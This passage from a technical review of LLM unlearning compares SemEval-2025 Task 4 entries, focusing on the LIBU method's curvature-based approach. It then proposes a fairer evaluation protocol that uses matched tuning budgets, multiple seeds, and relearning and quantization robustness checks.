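Here $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the forget and retain gradients, and $\lambda$ is a damping constant. The second phase continues on the forget set with Sophia, again using squared gradients.

The table shows the five best entries for the 7-billion-parameter model, along with LIBU. LIBU's scores are the best that Kudelya and Shirnin report themselves. Ramakrishna and colleagues rank the LIBU team ninth of eleven by performance.

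| Place | Team | Main idea | Final score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AILS-NTUA | GradDiff with LoRA and extra retain data | 0.706 | 0.443 |
| 2 | ZJUKLAB | Merging two unlearned models | 0.487 | 0.471 |
| 3 | YNU | Random labels, then alternating ascent and descent | 0.470 | 0.436 |
| 4 | Mr. Snuffleupagus | RMU on three selected layers | 0.376 | 0.485 |
| 5 | ishumei-Chinchunmei | A reciprocal forget loss | 0.326 | 0.481 |
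| 9 | Lacuna Inc. | LIBU | 0.254 | 0.483 |

LIBU's three reported settings scored 0.157, 0.221 and 0.254. These scores are even weaker than they look, because leaving the original model unchanged would score about 0.165. Its MMLU accuracy of 0.494 contributes 0.165 to the three-part average, and it would get almost nothing for the other two parts because it had memorized the forget set. All three LIBU settings got 0 for the membership attack.

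Kudelya and Shirnin compare LIBU with simpler baselines. Gradient ascent scored 0.394 and GradDiff 0.243, but both fell below the MMLU limit. NPO stayed above it and scored 0.188, less than LIBU's best setting. The comparison with NPO is not very informative, though, because LIBU's table probably uses the organizers' baseline results. The organizers ran those baselines with a single learning rate, $10^{-5}$, and describe them as leaving room for improvement. Their formula for NPO also has no retain loss, whereas LIBU uses the retain set through its Fisher estimate.

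As with Fisher Removal, the damping makes it doubtful that curvature had much influence in LIBU's first phase. The best setting used $\lambda = 0.001$. By the same arithmetic, if the gradient norm is 1, at most 1,000 weights can have a curvature estimate above $\lambda$. Because of limited computing resources, Kudelya and Shirnin did not test LIBU without the influence step or without Sophia.

These results don't show that curvature hurts, because the entries also differed in their losses, data sampling and choice of layers. The winning team's careful mixing of forget and retain data may explain its lead. Software problems also affected the ranking. The organizers had to modify almost all the programs to run on their machine. One team's 7-billion-parameter entry stopped early because of a bug, while its corrected version came third on the smaller model. Still, several entries without second-order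 methods did much better than LIBU under the same limit.

An automatic learning rate could reduce the need for tuning. JU-CSE-NLP'25, the team listed eleventh, used one with a normalized version of GradDiff that Bu and colleagues introduced in 2024. The team's low place is weak evidence against the idea, for the same reasons as with LIBU.

### The design of a fair test

A fair test would use one objective, such as NPO with a retain loss, and change only how the method uses curvature. It would compare AdamW, SOUL, SAM and CurvDelta. It would also need the controls without useful curvature described earlier, such as SOUL without its curvature average and CurvDelta with random directions.

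Each method would get the same total computing time for tuning, with search ranges fixed in advance. On the hardware that Xiao and colleagues used, ten hours would allow 67 fine-tuning runs but only 35 CurvDelta runs. A second comparison with equal numbers of trials would show whether a method is better but slower, or better only because it had more time. Memory needs a separate limit because some methods won't fit on a smaller card, however long they run.

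The researchers would then publish every run, including the failures, and compare forgetting at the same utility. If the original model's utility is 66, for example, they could consider only runs with a utility of at least 64 and select, for each method, the one closest to the retrained model on the forget set. This avoids comparing a run that changes the model slightly under one method with a run that changes it heavily under another. To keep lucky runs from inflating the results, they would choose settings on one group of TOFU authors and report results on another, which requires a second retrained model.

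The final runs need several seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a one-point gain in utility would be weak evidence.

The selected models should also go through relearning and 4-bit quantization, because the scores right after unlearning are not enough. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), from the team that came second in the competition, argues that membership attacks and text overlap can't fully establish whether unlearning succeeded. In the relearning test, the attacker would train on some facts and test on others, as Deeb and Roger did, trying several learning rates on each model and keeping the most successful one. Otherwise a model could seem robust merely because the attacker's usual learning rate doesn't suit it. The retrained model should go through the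 same attack, because any accuracy it gains must come from learning or guessing. Only recovery beyond that level shows that the unlearned model still had the knowledge.
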